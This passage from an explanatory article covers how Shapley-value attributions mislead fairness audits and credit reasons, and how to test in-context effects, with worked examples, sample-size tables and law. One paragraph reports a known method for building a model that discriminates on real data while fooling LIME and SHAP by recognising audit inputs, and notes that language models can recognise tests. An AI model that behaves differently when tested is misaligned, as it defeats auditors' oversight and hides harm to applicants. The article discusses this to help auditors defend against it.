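| **Technical jobs** | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
| **Care jobs** | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| **All jobs** | 55% | 55% | 0 |

An auditor who looks only at the bottom row will report that sex makes no difference, although it changes the chance of an interview by 10 points for each kind of job, in opposite directions. If 80% of the applications were for technical jobs, the average effect in the same model would be −6 points.

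Even for one kind of job, the difference in selection rates would pass the four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb that Ferrara (2026) gives as an example of a fixed threshold in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. Under this rule, a group passes if its selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Here the lower rate is 83% of the higher one.

This model meets some formal definitions of fairness but not others. Raskutti and colleagues describe these definitions as different senses in which a protected attribute can be irrelevant. The model satisfies demographic parity, which requires decisions to be statistically independent of the attribute. It even satisfies their formula for counterfactual fairness, because that formula compares results for the whole population if everyone were a man with results if everyone were a woman. It fails individual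 fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar individuals.

Shapley values reveal part of the problem. With all these applications as the background, a woman's chance of getting a technical job is 5 points below the average, and the Shapley value splits this equally between her sex and the job. Her sex gets −2.5, although a man with the same application would have had a chance 10 points higher. When a woman applies for a care job, her sex gets +2.5, so the average over all women is zero.

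Ferrara proposes a test for biases that cancel out in this way. A second classifier predicts each person's group from the attributions alone, and if it does better than chance, the model is treating the groups differently. The test would catch a model that raises women's scores for one feature and lowers them equally for another. But it would miss the bias in the table. Half of the women and half of the men have −2.5 for both sex and job, and the rest have +2.5 for both, so the classifier can't infer anyone's sex from the attributions unless it also receives the job.

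### Advice that leaves someone worse off

An attribution can also mislead the person it is about. Suppose a lender's model gives 0 points to an applicant with a low income and little debt. Large debts alone lower the score to −2, and a high income alone raises it to 6. An applicant with both gets 7, perhaps because people who repay large debts out of a high income have proved reliable. Large debts therefore lower a low-income applicant's score by 2 points but raise a high-income applicant's score by 1.

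The lender requires 8 points and refuses an applicant who has a high income and large debts. Large debts lower an applicant's score by 2 points without a high income but raise it by 1 point with one. Against the baseline with neither, her debt has a Shapley value of (−2 + 1)/2 = −0.5, so the lender tells her that it counted against her. She spends her savings on paying it off and applies again, but her score falls from 7 to 6.

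Vo and colleagues recommend a different kind of explanation, which names a specific change and the prediction that would follow. If the lender had told this applicant that paying off her debt would take her from 7 points to 6, she would have kept her savings. Vo and colleagues prove that such recommendations never harm people who follow them only when the benefit is worth the cost and who otherwise change nothing. The guarantee assumes that the model stays the same and that people can make exactly the recommended change.

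### Testing the suspected modifiers first

Both mistakes are avoidable if the auditor measures in-context effects before interpreting any attribution. The procedure has five steps.

1. Name the feature of interest and the facts that might modify it, before looking at any results. Useful candidates are facts that could excuse or aggravate an act, and the objects of attitudes and commitments, such as what a person enjoys or has promised. Since nobody has measured how common reversals are in general, the choice has to come from knowledge of the subject.
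2. Build the test cases. For tabular data, use a factorial design, which includes every combination of the feature and the suspected modifiers. For texts, write matched pairs that differ only in the feature, and write such pairs for each context. Use several underlying cases and several wordings.
3. Run the model and estimate the in-context effect separately for each context, with a confidence interval.
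4. Report every context in which the sign changes, and give the effects on both sides of the change.
5. Use attributions to look for modifiers that nobody suspected, then test these on new cases in the same way.

Attributions are useful in the last step even when their signs are wrong. In the invented model, the gap between enjoyment's Shapley values in a harmless act (+2) and a cruel one (+0.5) is a good reason to test cruelty as a modifier, even though the second value has the wrong sign. In *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, a talk to US insurance regulators, Sheh (2026) describes a simple way to look for such gaps. The analyst plots a feature's Shapley values for many cases and colours each point by a second feature. Without the colours, the plot does not show how features depend on one another. Sheh warns that a full picture requires many such plots, so the methods that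 split cases into regions are better when there are many features.

### How many answers an audit needs

Because a language model's yes/no verdict can vary between runs, the auditor has to compare proportions. For verdicts near 50%, the usual approximation for the number of answers in each cell of the design is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × k × 0.25 / d².

Here d is the difference to detect, written as a proportion, and k is the number of cells in the comparison. k is 2 for a feature's effect in one context (with and without the feature) and 4 for the difference between its effects in two contexts. The number 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting an effect where there is none (the significance level), and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d (the power).

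| What the auditor wants to detect | Answers per cell | Cells | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A 10-point effect in one context** | 392 | 2 | 784 |
| **A 5-point effect in one context** | 1,568 | 2 | 3,136 |
| **A 10-point difference between the effects in two contexts** | 784 | 4 | 3,136 |
| **A reversal from +10 to −10 points** | about 515 | 4 | about 2,060 |

The last row needs a separate calculation because effects can differ without reversing. Effects of +15 and +5 also differ by 10 points, but both are positive. To report a reversal, the auditor should find an effect clearly above zero in one context and clearly below zero in the other. With 392 answers per cell, the auditor has an 80% chance of making each finding, but only a 64% chance of making both. About 515 answers per cell raise the chance of making both to 80%.

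Small audits can miss large reversals. With 100 answers per cell, an auditor can reliably detect only effects of about 20 points or more, or differences between effects of about 28 points or more. An audit of this size would usually miss the 10-point bias in the hiring example. Ferrara recommends calculating the smallest detectable disparity for each group and treating anything smaller as undecided, and this is a good rule for contexts too. A finding of no reversal means little unless the auditor also reports how large a reversal the audit could have detected.

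Testing many contexts raises the opposite risk, a false positive. Three yes/no modifiers create eight contexts. If the feature has no effect in any of them, eight separate tests at the 5% level have about a 34% chance of producing at least one false positive. Dividing the significance level by eight keeps the overall risk at 5% or below, but detecting a 10-point effect then takes about 640 answers per cell instead of 392, or roughly 10,200 in total.

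Matched pairs can considerably reduce the number of queries needed. Two versions of the same text usually get the same verdict, and only the pairs with different verdicts help measure the effect. If the model answers "yes" only to the first version in 15% of pairs and only to the second in 5%, the effect is again 10 points, but about 155 pairs are enough. The pairs should all be different, because asking about one pair hundreds of times gives a precise result that may not hold for any other story.

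### What direct tests miss

A factorial test is reliable only for the contexts it includes. An auditor who never thinks of a comedy roast will not learn that enjoyment counts in favor of a cruel joke again when the target has agreed to it. Ten yes/no modifiers create 1,024 contexts, too many to test thoroughly with a noisy model. Random sampling helps somewhat. If the feature reverses in 5% of contexts, a random sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of including at least one where it does, though the auditor still needs enough answers in that context to recognize the reversal.

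A factorial design includes every combination of facts, so, like the marginal method, it can produce cases that never occur, such as Sheh's example of a one-year-old who is six feet tall. Auditors should remove impossible cases. They should keep rare ones, because an unusual fact may reverse a reason, but report them separately.

A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues, who showed how to build a model that discriminates on real data but whose LIME and SHAP explanations look innocent. The trick works because the model can distinguish real inputs from the odd ones these methods create. It would work equally well against a factorial test full of implausible applicants. Language models can sometimes recognize a test from its wording, even if nobody designed them to cheat. The best precaution is to start from real cases,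 change one fact, and mix the altered cases with ordinary ones.

Auditors can also examine decisions the model made before the audit, when nothing indicated that it was being tested. Ferrara presents a method for rankings that removes what the legitimate features explain and checks whether the remainder is associated with a protected attribute. In the hiring example, removing the effect of the job leaves +5 points for half of the women and −5 for the other half, and the same for the men. The auditor would therefore find no association with gender in the combined records and would have to examine each kind of job separately. Past records also can't rule out that an unrecorded difference between the applicants explains the result.

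### When the law requires reasons

As of July 2026, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires US lenders to give refused applicants reasons (eCFR, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*). Guidance from the CFPB (2025), the US consumer finance regulator, applies this duty to lenders that use AI, which must disclose their specific reasons even if applicants would be surprised or upset to learn what data counted. The CFPB's official interpretation of the regulation requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe" the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

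A list of principal reasons can include a conditional one. These rules don't prevent a lender from writing "amount of debt for an applicant with your income", and the regulation's sample form includes "excessive obligations in relation to income". But the lender doesn't have to be this precise, because the CFPB lets a notice name a factor without giving its direction.

This freedom does little harm when everyone knows which way a factor counts, but it is a serious defect when the factor reverses. In the invented lending model, a low-income applicant can lose points for having large debts and a high-income applicant for having small ones. Both could receive a notice that lists "amount of debt", and one of them would probably draw the wrong conclusion. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history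 of the 1976 amendments to the Act, which suggests that Congress wanted applicants to learn more than this. The history's examples of helpful reasons are short residence, a recent change of employment and an over-extended financial situation, all of which make the direction clear.

The high-income applicant who paid off her debts illustrates a worse problem. The lender listed debt as a reason for refusing her because its Shapley value was −0.5, yet in her case the debt had raised her score. Debt was a real factor in the model's output, but it brought her closer to approval, so it is hard to see how listing it as a reason for refusal describes the decision accurately. Lenders that choose principal reasons by attribution should therefore check each one against its in-context effect, which usually takes one more run of the model.

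Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, including many in hiring and consumer credit. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organization that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The article doesn't require the explanation to be a list of factors or to give a number for each one, so an organization is free to explain that a large debt counted against someone because their income was low. Whether it must do so is less clear, since "main elements" could mean only the factors. The word "meaningful" supports requiring such an explanation when whether one factor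 counts for or against a person depends on another, because naming the factor alone would tell them very little.

The people who make the final decision also need conditional reasons. Baum and colleagues argue that a human decision-maker can be properly responsible for a decision based on a system's output only if an explanation of that output is available. In their example, Herbert, a personnel manager, may be responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her if he could not have known that her race influenced the ranking. If the company's audit reported that sex or race has no effect on average, he would still be in this position.

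### A checklist for reporting attributions

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use local additive attributions. Three items specify the question: the model and output, the definition and display of the features, and the baseline. Four specify the method, including how it fills in absent features and how large its approximation error is. The last three cover evidence: checks that the attributions depend on what the model learned, a measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and the known failure modes that apply.

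The checklist would prevent several of the misreadings in this section. A reader who knows the baseline can work out what comparison a sign refers to, and one who knows whether the numbers are signed won't mistake importance for direction. But it has no item for interactions, or for contexts in which a feature's effect changes sign. Sarpong and Commey illustrate the checklist with a 14-feature credit-risk model. Their sample report gives the baseline as 1,000 records from the training data, states that the calculation is exact, and includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. A reader still couldn't tell from the report whether more debt counts against every applicant.

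The item on faithfulness doesn't fill this gap, because a wrong sign on a small effect hardly changes most of the measures it recommends. An eleventh item would be more useful. Under it, researchers would report the in-context effects, the contexts tested and the smallest reversal the test could have detected for each feature whose direction matters to the study's conclusions. Sarpong and Commey offer their list as a proposal rather than an agreed standard, so an item could be added.

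### Shapley values in financial risk management

In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) argue that Shapley values suit finance because they are consistent with what experts already know. Their central guarantee is that a feature that does not lower the output in any context never gets a negative attribution. They also prove that if one feature always matters more than another, it gets at least as large an attribution.

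One of their examples lets a reader check the assumption behind the guarantee. A language model estimated the probability that a company described as "a leading marketplace" belongs to the technology sector. Adding "AI" to the description raised the probability from 24% to 82%, or from 5% to 56% when the description already included "lending". The word raised the probability by a similar amount in both contexts, so its Shapley value of about +0.55 has the right sign and is close to both effects.

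Chen and Guo's main application covers the risk sections of companies' annual reports. GPT-5.2 gave each section a risk score from 0 to 10, and the Shapley value divided the score among the section's headings. Silicon Valley Bank's last annual report before its collapse in March 2023 scored 10.0. Credit risks received 4.04 points, market and liquidity risks 2.75, and general risk factors 0.22. Chen and Guo regard this division as sensible, since rising interest rates and a lack of liquidity brought the bank down. The score is weaker evidence, because Wells Fargo's 2024 report also scored 10.0, and a recent language model's training data may well include Silicon Valley Bank's collapse.

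Chen and Guo reason that each heading describes material risks, so its attribution should never be negative. This is an assumption about how GPT-5.2 responds to the text. A heading may also mention hedges, reserves or insurance, which could lower the score when another heading has already described the risk they protect against. A heading could have a positive Shapley value and still lower the score in such cases.

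Checking the assumption that no heading ever lowers the score would take little extra work. With six headings, an exact calculation already requires a score for all 64 combinations, and comparing these scores gives each heading's effect in 32 contexts. Chen and Guo repeated the calculation 30 times, so an analyst could also separate real decreases from random variation. If the assumption holds, the guarantee applies and the signs are reliable.

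Chen and Guo also suggest that a method that behaves well under such conditions deserves more trust in complex cases where those conditions may not hold. This is the weakest part of their argument, because the Shapley value meets all of their requirements and still assigns +0.5 to enjoyment in a cruel act that enjoyment made worse. A risk manager deciding which exposure to reduce would be safer relying on the in-context effect of removing each exposure.
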